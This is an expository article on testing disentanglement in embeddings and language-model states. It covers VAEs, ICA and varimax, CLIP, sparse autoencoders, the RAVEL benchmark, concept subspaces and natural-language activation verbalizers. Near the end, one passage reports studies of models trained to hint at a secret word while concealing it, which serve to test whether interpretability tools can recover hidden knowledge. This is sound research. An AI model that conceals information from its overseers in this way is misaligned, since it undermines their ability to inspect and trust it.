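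In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) describe a face by three factors: the direction it points (a), skin brightness (s) and hair length (h). After a rotation, the first coordinate is 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, and the other two are similar mixtures. A generator can rebuild the face equally well from the rotated coordinates, but none of them represents a single factor.

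A failed coordinate test is therefore evidence about the model only if tests along other directions also fail, as they do when the embedding doesn't encode brightness. Otherwise, it is evidence only about the axes.

### Reading a factor and changing it

The direction that changes a property can differ from the weights used to read it, which Codes A and B don't show. Take the code (p, q) = (s + b, b). Size is p − q, so the weights for reading it are (1, −1). But changing size alone means changing p and keeping q fixed, which is a step in the direction (1, 0). A step of (1, −1) makes the object two levels larger and one level dimmer.

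Someone who trained a linear classifier to recognise size and then moved along its weights would wrongly conclude that the size direction also encodes brightness. The direction for reading a factor is the same as the direction for changing it when the factors lie at right angles and other properties don't interfere, as in Code B. Otherwise, it is safer to get the direction for changing size from pairs of inputs that differ only in size.

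### When training leaves the coordinates arbitrary

Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, gives a short proof for models that predict from an embedding u with a weighted sum, w · u. If Q is any rotation, then

(Qᵀw) · (Qᵀu) = w · u.

Rotating the embeddings and the weights together doesn't change any predictions, so the training data provides no basis for choosing one set of axes over another. For example, the weights that read size are (1, 0) in Code A and (0.71, 0.71) in Code B. Papageorgiou concludes that interpretation should rest on predictions and relationships between embeddings, not on the values of particular coordinates.

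The same check works for other kinds of training. It tests whether the loss changes when we rotate the embedding and adjust the rest of the model to compensate.

| What the training uses | Does a rotation change the loss? |
|---|---|
| Only distances or inner products between embeddings | no |
| A linear prediction layer | no, if its weights rotate too |
| A plain autoencoder (no noise or penalty) | no, if the generator first undoes the rotation |
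| A VAE whose noise can stretch in any direction | no, with the usual target distribution |
| A standard VAE, with a separate spread for each coordinate | usually |
| Pairs of inputs whose embeddings must agree on some coordinates | yes, if the pairs are varied enough |

The choice of coordinates also matters if a later layer processes each one separately. For example, a layer that sets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which loses information. Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives about (1.41, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged.

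A loss that ignores rotation gives no reason to expect clean coordinates, but it doesn't rule them out. Training can produce some even without a term that favours them. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) examined BYOL, an image encoder trained without labels. On pictures of simple shapes, many coordinates carried information about one factor, some carried information about several, and others carried almost none.

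### The impossibility theorem

Rotation is the simplest case of a more general problem. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can disentangle every possible data set from unlabelled examples alone, even with unlimited data.

The theorem assumes at least two continuous, independent factors, so their joint density is the product p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). There are then infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though changing any one factor in z changes every component of f(z).

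The proof builds such a function. Suppose that size and brightness each vary evenly between 0 and 1, and take an object with size 0.84 and brightness 0.50.

1. Replace each factor by the share of objects with a lower value. For evenly spread factors this changes nothing, so the pair is still (0.84, 0.50).
2. Stretch each number so that it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The pair becomes (1.0, 0).
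3. Mix the two numbers using the formulas for Code B. The pair becomes (0.71, 0.71). Independent bell curves of equal width look the same from every angle, so the mixed numbers follow the same distribution as before.
4. Undo the stretching and the first replacement. The pair becomes (0.76, 0.76).

An object with size 0.50 and the same brightness ends up at (0.50, 0.50), so changing size alone changes both new factors. Yet over all the objects, the new factors are independent and evenly spread, like size and brightness.

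Two processes could have generated the images. One chooses a size and a brightness and draws the object, while the other chooses values of the new factors, converts them into a size and a brightness, and then draws the object. Both produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a method that uses only the images must return the same embedding for both. If that embedding is disentangled for one set of factors, it is entangled for the other.

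The theorem allows any process for drawing images, however contrived. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors. Locatello and colleagues agree that disentanglement may be possible in practice, but only if the method has a built-in preference that suits the data. The theorem is about learning an embedding, so a tester with labelled examples can still check whether a finished one separates size from brightness.

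### Why VAEs often line up with the factors

Training a VAE also favours particular coordinate axes, though not by design. Rolínek and colleagues attribute this to the noise. A standard VAE sets the spread of its noise separately for each coordinate, so the noise can stretch along the axes but not diagonally. The penalty rises as the noise shrinks, so the training loss is lower when the least noisy coordinates are the ones that affect the picture most.

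Their example is a generator that turns two coordinates, x and y, into the three numbers 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. If the noise has variances σₓ² and σᵧ², the average squared error it causes is

50σₓ² + 3σᵧ².

The penalty effectively fixes the product σₓσᵧ. If the product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√150, or about 24.5, with little noise on x and much more on y. After a 45-degree rotation of the embedding, the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ², with a minimum of about 52.4. The minimum is higher because both coordinates now affect the output strongly, so noise on either one adds substantially to the error.

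The preference for the axes disappears when the factors change the image equally. If two factors change the image in unrelated ways, by amounts a and b per unit, the smallest error is 2ab with the factors on the axes and a² + b² after a 45-degree rotation. The difference is (a − b)², which is zero when a = b. Horizontal and vertical movement change an image by similar amounts, which may explain why the best of the 50 VAEs that Friede and colleagues trained on horizontal and vertical position had learned a rotated grid.

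Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the noise in a β-VAE stretch in any direction. On images of simple shapes, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. On synthetic data generated by a linear formula, it fell from 0.99 to 0.71. These drops are good evidence that the shape of the noise matters. Even before the change, though, the score on the shape images was only 0.33 out of 1, so the alignment can be far from complete.

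Disentanglement also depends on chance. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE-based methods with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven data sets. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start. One model's result on the coordinate test is therefore weak evidence for or against its training method.

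They found no reliable way to pick the good runs without labels. With the same disentanglement measure on both data sets, settings that scored best on one matched or beat a randomly chosen model on the other only 59% of the time.

### What pairs of inputs add

Pairs of inputs can supply the missing information without labels. Two objects with the same size but different brightness agree on one coordinate in Code A and differ on both in Code B. Requiring some coordinate to agree during training whenever two objects share a factor therefore rules out Code B.

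Locatello and colleagues prove a general version in their 2020 work on weak supervision. The model is trained on pairs of images that differ in a known number of factors, without labels for which factors differ. With unlimited data, any model that fits the pairs and meets the theorem's conditions must give each factor its own coordinate, though the coordinates may be stretched, reversed or reordered. The factors must be continuous and independent, and the process that generates the images must be smooth and reversible.

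The pairs must also vary enough to distinguish each factor from the others. If size and brightness always change together or stay the same together, the pairs can't show that they are separate factors.

Their practical method doesn't require the number of changed factors as input. For each pair, it compares the two bell curves on every coordinate and sets a threshold halfway between the smallest mismatch and the largest. Where the mismatch is below the threshold, it replaces both curves with their average, so the two embeddings match on that coordinate. Models trained this way clearly outscored unsupervised ones across five data sets, and scored even higher when fewer factors changed in each pair. A failed coordinate test means more for such a model, because its training encouraged the factors to line up with the axes.

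### Choosing the axes before testing

Most people receive a finished embedding and can't change how it was trained. They can still choose new axes from the embeddings themselves and run the one-coordinate test on those. Three common methods look for different patterns:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on.
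- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for axes whose values are as independent as possible. In practice, it first rescales the embeddings to have equal spread in every direction, then rotates them so that the values on each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible. Mixtures of independent quantities tend to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves.
- Varimax looks for a rotation in which each input has large values on a few axes and values near zero on the rest. It maximises the sum, over all axes, of the mean of x⁴ minus the square of the mean of x².

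The sixteen objects show how much the choice matters. Kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and equals 3 for a bell curve. Size and brightness each have a kurtosis of 1.64, while u and v each have 2.32.

| Method | Axes it chooses for the sixteen objects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | no preference | the variance is 1.25 in every direction |
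| ICA | size and brightness | their kurtosis is furthest from 3 |
| Varimax, after subtracting the mean | u and v | their kurtosis is highest |

So varimax turns a disentangled code into an entangled one here. Varimax suits factors that are absent from most inputs and strong in a few. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* that varimax finds the right axes, apart from their order and signs, if the factors are independent and all have a kurtosis above 3. A factor present in one input in ten, for example, has a kurtosis of about 8.

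*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives corresponding conditions for the other two methods, PCA and ICA. PCA recovers factors that are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the embedding. ICA allows other angles, but the factors must be independent and at most one may be normally distributed. Both results assume that the embedding is a linear mixture of the factors. Under this assumption, ICA can work despite the impossibility theorem, because the theorem's alternative factors usually require a nonlinear transformation. But if all the factors are normally distributed, a rotation can produce the alternative factors, so ICA fails.

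Correlation between factors also makes them harder to separate. In the world of ten objects, where size and brightness are correlated, the variance is 1.8 along u and 0.3 along v, so PCA picks u and v even when it starts from Code A. Leemann and colleagues describe a real classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most of its pictures of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds. A method that assumes independent factors may fail to separate the jack-o'-lantern from the dark background.

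Their alternative looks for directions along which small changes affect separate pixels or, in a looser version, produce changes in the picture that are perpendicular to each other. They prove that this can recover even strongly correlated factors, provided the encoder responds only to changes in the factors. In their experiments, it matched the true factors up to 29% better than competing methods.

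### Words at the ends of the axes

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to word embeddings with 300 coordinates and read the words with the highest values on each new axis. One axis had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars", "car" and "ferrari". Some words scored high on two axes: "ferrari" on the cars axis and an Italian axis, and "kurosawa" on a film axis and a Japanese axis.

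A more systematic test added a random intruder to the top five words on each axis and measured how clearly it stood out. For instance, "hamster" should be easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". The intruder stood out most on the ICA axes, which scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax and 1.13 for PCA. The top words on the ICA axes therefore belong together more clearly, but this doesn't show that a change along an axis would leave every other property unchanged.

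The comparison across languages is more impressive. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages, each trained on its own text, and then used translations to match the axes. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in all seven. PCA axes matched much less well under the same procedure, so the freedom to choose which axes to pair can't explain the ICA result.

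They also tested the axes by using them to translate English words into five other languages. On one collection of embeddings, the top answer was right 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. They then applied a different random rotation and rescaling to each language's embeddings. ICA was still right 18.6% of the time, while the accuracy of a standard method that learns a rotation from known translations fell from 85% to 19%. ICA evidently finds much the same axes regardless of the original coordinates.

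ICA can also isolate a simple difference between texts. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied it to 25 current text-embedding models. In one model, the average difference between English sentences and their French translations was concentrated on one of 32 ICA axes, while another model had no such peak. With too many axes, the peaks disappeared or the algorithm failed to converge, which Myntti and colleagues attribute to their small, uniform data sets. A missing axis may therefore reflect the ICA settings rather than the model.

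### A test for preferred directions in CLIP

Any of these methods will return axes, even from noise. Zhao and colleagues designed a test of whether embeddings contain any structure for the methods to find, and applied it to CLIP, a model that gives images and their captions similar embeddings. The test relies on noise being distributed the same way in every direction, whereas embeddings that contain distinct concepts should favour some directions over others.

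The test works as follows:

1. Arrange the embeddings as a table with one row per image, and use singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, to find the main directions of variation. Rescale these to have equal spread, because a cloud that is merely longer in one direction would otherwise seem to contain a concept. Drop the first direction, which mostly records the average embedding.
2. Calculate two statistics. One is the average distance of the axes' kurtosis from 3. The other is the highest varimax value that any rotation can achieve.
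3. Give every row its own random rotation, keeping its length, and calculate both statistics again. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the share of randomised copies that score at least as high as the real embeddings. This is the p-value.

Each row needs its own rotation to destroy any directions that the rows share. Applying one rotation to the whole table would only change the axes, as between Codes A and B, and would leave the highest varimax value the same. The row lengths also need to stay fixed, because a few unusually long vectors could raise the kurtosis without favouring any direction.

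For photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, both statistics were far outside the range of the randomised copies. Two controls behaved as they should:

| Input | p-value, kurtosis | p-value, varimax |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP embeddings of random-noise images | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Random numbers in place of embeddings | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The noise images are the more useful control because they pass through CLIP. They show that the model doesn't create strong preferred directions from just any input. The main text lists the CLIP version tested as the larger ViT-L/14, but the appendix lists it as the smaller ViT-B/32.

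This is good evidence that CLIP's embeddings of photographs have preferred directions. It isn't evidence that those directions are CLIP's own coordinates, since the varimax statistic would be the same after any rotation of the whole table. It also doesn't show that the directions correspond to separate factors, because two clusters of images would produce preferred directions too, whatever the reason for the clusters. A negative result wouldn't show that factors are missing. Two independent factors with bell curves of equal width would look the same from every angle, even in a perfectly disentangled embedding.

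Zhao and colleagues then used varimax to find 50 axes in CLIP embeddings and tested whether removing some of them had the intended effect. In the Waterbirds data set, the kind of bird is correlated with the background, so a classifier can go wrong by relying on the background. They removed the axes whose best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. Accuracy on the worst-classified group of images rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 axes gave only 39.0%, so almost all of the gain came from removing the background axes rather than from compressing the embeddings.

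The same approach barely improved the classification of hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where eyeglasses were the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 75.1% after the removal, compared with 74.9% for the rebuilt embeddings. Some of CLIP's factors seem to be separable along varimax axes, but the success on Waterbirds doesn't extend to every pair of label and misleading cue.

### Can a search find a clean axis in anything?

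If testers may choose any direction, they never have to count a failed coordinate test against a model. A sceptic could object that testers who try enough directions will find one that looks clean in any embedding.

The objection is sound for large embeddings and small samples. A rotation has one adjustable angle in two dimensions, but 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 in 512 dimensions. With 500 labelled images and 512 coordinates, a linear formula can usually reproduce any labels exactly, even if they were assigned by coin flips. On new images, the formula for the coin flips would be right only half the time. The tester should therefore choose the direction using one set of examples and test it, unchanged, on another.

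Searches without labels carry a similar risk. If a tester examines 50 unrelated axes and each has a 5% chance of looking meaningful by accident, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Testers can account for this by running the whole search again on randomised data. The varimax test on CLIP does this by looking for the best rotation of every randomised copy as well as of the real embeddings. Comparing the best axis from the real data with an arbitrary axis from the randomised data would favour the real data.

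An untrained model is also a useful comparison. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* reports that a network with 1,000 coordinates and random weights scored 61.4 out of 100 on a common disentanglement measure, close to the scores of many trained VAEs with ten coordinates. With so many coordinates, the measure's classifier can easily find some that help. Testing on new images alone wouldn't expose this problem, because a random network can preserve real information about its input.

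| Comparison | What a clear difference or a repeated result supports |
|---|---|
| New inputs, with the direction already fixed | the direction is not an accident of the first sample |
| The same search with shuffled labels | the labels have a real relationship to the embedding |
| The same search with each embedding rotated separately | the embeddings share preferred directions |
| The same search on an untrained model | training contributed to the result |
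| The same search on separately trained models | the axis does not depend on one training run |

A search can also do less than the sceptic claims. For example, no straight direction can separate the factors in s + 4b, which has only one dimension. The restriction to straight directions matters because if the tester could use any formula, every code that keeps the sixteen objects distinct would count as separating their factors.

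Held-out data may not show that an axis has been misidentified, because new inputs may have the same correlations as the old ones. Among the ten linked objects, u has a correlation of 0.93 with size, so a tester could mistake it for a size axis and see the same correlation in any large new sample of those objects. Across all sixteen objects, the correlation is only 0.71. Some pairs among the ten also show the mistake. Objects (1, 1) and (1, 2) are the same size, but u is 1.41 for the first and 2.12 for the second.

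## The same test inside language models

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Each list is the model's internal state at that token and can replace the embedding in the test. The tester changes the state partway through the layers, lets the remaining layers run and looks at the answer. The remaining layers act as the generator, and they are the same layers that process the state in normal use.

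A single coordinate is seldom the right thing to change, because the coordinates may be arbitrary, as in Code B, and the model may represent more properties than it has coordinates. Researchers call these properties features, and one might be "this is about Texas" or "this sentence is a question". According to the superposition hypothesis, a model fits in the extra features by giving them directions that overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few features are present in any one text.

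Suppose three features share two coordinates, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads each feature by taking the inner product of the state with its direction and setting negative results to zero. If only the second feature is present, the layer gets the correct readings of 0, 1 and 0. Adding the first feature at strength 1 moves the state to (0.5, 0.87) and changes the readings to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which halves the reading for the second feature. Starting from a state of zero, the same change would give the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0, so the result depends on the base example. In 4,096 coordinates the overlaps are much smaller, since two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, but many small overlaps can add up.

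### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate overlapping features. It turns the state h into a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, …, most of them zero, and rebuilds the state as

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and c is a fixed offset. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the strengths. To perturb feature i, the tester changes its strength from fᵢ to fᵢ′:

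h′ = h + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ.

This adds only the change and keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Replacing the whole state with its reconstruction can make the model much worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in a forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time typically made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

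*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training doesn't reward directions that people can understand. A person or a language model names the features afterwards, by looking at the inputs on which each feature is strongest and noting what they share. These extreme-value lists have the same weakness as the list of lemon photographs. A feature labelled "Texas" may instead respond to something that tends to accompany Texas.

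### Decoding a state

The quickest way to decode a state is to find the vocabulary items that match it best, which is nearest-neighbour decoding with the vocabulary as the gallery. A language model normally does this at its last layer, where it compares the state with a vector for every token. The "logit lens" applies the same comparison to a state from an earlier layer, or to a direction on its own.

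However, an earlier layer may not use the same directions as the last one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced the J-lens, which uses Jacobians, tables of how much each output number changes when an input number changes slightly. Averaging them over many positions in many texts gives one fixed formula per layer for turning states into tokens. In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) found that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their version sorts the states into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. It was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

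Some concepts can't be named by a single token, so *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) computes a direction for each candidate phrase and ranks the phrases by how well they match the state. One of its controls keeps the candidates fixed and swaps in a different state. If the ranking stayed the same, the top phrase would be a hub, and its rank would not be evidence about the state.

A second way to decode is to let the model finish its answer. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and added one for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a list of matching words because it shows that the model uses the feature. But "Sacramento" shows only one effect of the change. To find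 out whether the change also affected the time zone or the language, the tester has to ask about each.

The third way is to train another model to describe the state in words, which the end of this section covers.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute of a city

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, *RAVEL*, to study those further questions systematically. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. They tested Llama2-7B on 2,800 of these entities, using prompts it usually completes correctly.

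Each test uses two prompts, such as the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor prompt "Tokyo is a large city". The tester copies part of the model's state at "Tokyo" into its state at "Paris" and lets the model continue. If the copied part encodes the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. The tester then repeats this with the base prompt "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French.

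For a part of the state that is supposed to carry attribute A, the scores are:

- **Cause:** the share of prompts about A for which the answer changes to the donor's value.
- **Iso:** the share of prompts about the other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two. When the part is a subspace (all the points that some set of directions can reach), the swap is

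h′ = h + WᵀW(h_donor − h),

where the rows of W are unit vectors at right angles that span the subspace. In Code B, let the base have size 1 and brightness 2 and the donor size 3 and brightness 0. Both have u = 2.12, so copying u does nothing. Copying the part along the size direction, (0.71, 0.71), gives size 3 and brightness 2, as it should.

The methods differ in how they choose the part to copy. PCA and the sparse autoencoder first find directions without labels, and a classifier then selects those that help to predict the attribute. RLAP finds the subspace that a linear classifier relies on for its predictions. DBM and DAS are trained on the swaps. DBM selects from the state's own coordinates, while DAS can select a subspace in any orientation. MDBM and MDAS are also trained to keep the other attributes unchanged. The table gives the results in percent; the last two columns are for cities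 that were not used in training.

| Method | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
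| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

A method that changed nothing would have an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0, for an overall score of about 50. On the birth years of unseen laureates, DBM almost never changed the year, but its Iso of 98.6 and Cause of 0.3 still average just under 50. Half of the methods in the table therefore do no better overall than leaving the model alone, and even the 60.1 for MDAS is modest.

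The separate scores are more informative. DAS changed the intended attribute of a new city 73% of the time, but it often changed other attributes too. In one case, copying the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Training against side effects raised Iso from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowered Cause to 57.1. Copying a larger part generally raised Cause but lowered Iso.

Directions also did better than coordinates. DAS beat DBM, and MDAS beat MDBM, by 4 to 12 points, which supports the argument that a coordinate test may fail because of the axes. Being able to read an attribute also did not guarantee being able to change it. A linear classifier identified the continent of a new city with 96% accuracy from an early layer, but the subspace that RLAP found for continent had a Cause score of only 21%.

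The layer also matters. For a city's country, Iso under MDAS rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing only layer 8 would have shown much more entanglement.

Country and language were hard to separate with every method, as were latitude and longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. The same pairs were difficult for all five methods that learned from labels, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from how any one method was trained.

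Listing country and continent as separate attributes is a problem because a country determines its continent. A city in Japan that is still in Europe is like a large dim object in the world of ten objects. Each part of the swapped state comes from a real prompt, but there may be no real prompt that produces the combination. If the tester changes only the country and the model answers "Asia", RAVEL counts this as a side effect, even though the model may have correctly inferred the continent from the new country. Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may be inseparable and treat this as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

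### Altering a single feature

The sparse autoencoder's average for cities combines two opposite failures. The features selected for language had an Iso of 91.8 but a Cause of 5.0, so the swap had little effect. Those selected for country had a Cause of 70.0 but an Iso of 40.4, so the swap also changed much else.

The experiment's design weakens this evidence against single features. The classifier selected a group of features for each attribute, and the autoencoder was small, with 16,384 features and 100,000 training sentences for each type of entity. Huang and colleagues also ran each altered state through the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which could itself cause side effects. An autoencoder trained on more varied text might separate country and language more cleanly.

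Shone and Dunlap (2026) question whether the autoencoder is necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they work with the model's own neurons instead. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by its activation. They report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts together, and that adding a neuron's vector steers a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. In RAVEL's terms, successful steering is evidence of Cause but doesn't establish Iso, because a vector that stands for one concept may still affect several answers once later layers have used it.

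In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition. That evidence comes from an image network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neurons in the last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata blames the network's design, because ordinary improvements to it made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. The essay calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a neuron that is easy to name would still need to be tested for side effects.

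### One concept, several subspaces

RAVEL needs a model that answers questions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use classifiers instead, so their measures also work for models that don't generate text. They split the state into a subspace for one concept and the remainder, then train linear classifiers on each part:

- **Retention** is the accuracy of reading the concept from its subspace, and **leakage** is the accuracy of reading it from the remainder.
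- **Purity** is the error rate when reading a different concept from the subspace, and **interference** is the error rate when reading that other concept from the remainder.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. Naowarat and colleagues applied this test to BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, using short biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. The table shows some of their results as percentages. "Ideal" is the best value the full state allows, although a small subspace can slightly exceed the ideal retention because its classifier generalises better.

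| Subspace | How they found it | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | classifier weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | random directions | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession | classifier weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | PCA on class averages | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
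| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The first two rows describe two different directions that are equally good for reading gender. Removing the classifier's direction hardly matters, because another classifier can still read gender from the remainder with 98.7% accuracy. BERT evidently stores the information more than once. A tester who changed only that direction could see no effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores gender. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the concept from the data used to fit it. On new biographies, a little gender information remained, with accuracy at 58.6% against an ideal of 53.5%.

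Whether profession appears disentangled from gender depends on the method used to find the profession subspace. With the same model, texts and concepts, a classifier can predict gender from the subspace with an error of 0.8% when the subspace comes from PCA on class averages, and 26.6% when it comes from LEACE. Even with the random directions, the error is 4.6%. Finding gender in a profession subspace is therefore weak evidence that the model links the two.

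The relation between the two concepts is also asymmetric. Removing the LEACE subspace for gender raises the error for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but removing the one for profession raises the error for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. Naowarat and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the subspaces. The gender subspace has one dimension, which is unlikely to overlap much with anything else, while the profession subspace has many. The asymmetry may therefore be due more to the number of categories than to BERT. Reports of such results should include both directions and the size of each subspace.

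The same study found a trade-off like RAVEL's in HuBERT, a speech model whose states have 768 coordinates. With LEACE fitted on 1,172 speakers, enlarging the speaker subspace from 40 to 500 dimensions cut leakage on new speakers from 39.7% to 6.9%. But purity fell from 89.0% to 30.2%, which means the larger subspace also held much of the information about which speech sounds people were making.

### Describing a state in words

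Testing with subspaces requires the tester to choose the concepts in advance. A model that describes states in words could reveal a change nobody had thought to look for. *LatentQA* trains a second language model on pairs of states and answers, so that it can answer open-ended questions about a state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together and doesn't need correct answers. A verbalizer turns the state into a short text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into a state. Both start from copies of the model under study and are first trained on summaries of the text that produced each state. Training then rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can recover the original state.

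The score is the share of variance that the reconstruction recovers, which was 0.6 to 0.8. Descriptions can score in that range and still omit a factor. In the sixteen-object world, size and brightness have equal variance, so descriptions that gave only the size would score 0.5. If a perturbation affects a property that contributes little to the variance, the description may omit that property both before and after the change.

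A perfect reconstruction wouldn't prove that the description is true either. Suppose a verbalizer always calls size "brightness" and brightness "size". The reconstructor trains alongside it and learns to swap them back, so it reconstructs every state exactly even though every description is wrong. Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that a text can identify a state in this way without explaining it. The practice on summaries and a penalty for drifting from their style together make such a wholesale swap unlikely, but neither checks individual claims.

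*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) did check individual claims, by reversing them one at a time and reconstructing the state again. A publicly released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B reconstructed states well above chance, partly by getting the gist right, but its individual claims were not reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the same pattern in their own descriptions. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the description might name a king the text never mentions. They found that claims recurring across neighbouring tokens were more trustworthy. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the source text from the state and have a separate model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

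There is also some evidence on how verbalizers describe altered states, which they aren't trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) built states by adding and subtracting, as in word analogies, and had a verbalizer describe them. The descriptions mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. This is encouraging for the perturbation test, but naming the right word doesn't show that the rest of the state stayed the same.

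*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The verbalizers' descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the verbalizers had been trained on the models before those models learned the secret. Verbalizers are commonly suspected of only rewriting the text around the token. They couldn't have copied the secret word from that text, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

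Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the process in reverse, using words to choose the perturbation. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction to add:

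h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the size of the step. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any errors they share. With a large enough step, the model ended the line with "mouse" or a related rhyme about half the time, and some of the completions were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The state therefore affects the rhyme. Whether it is a plan, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest, is harder to establish. Šekrst and Geld note of a similar experiment that the added direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond to it much as it would to an instruction.

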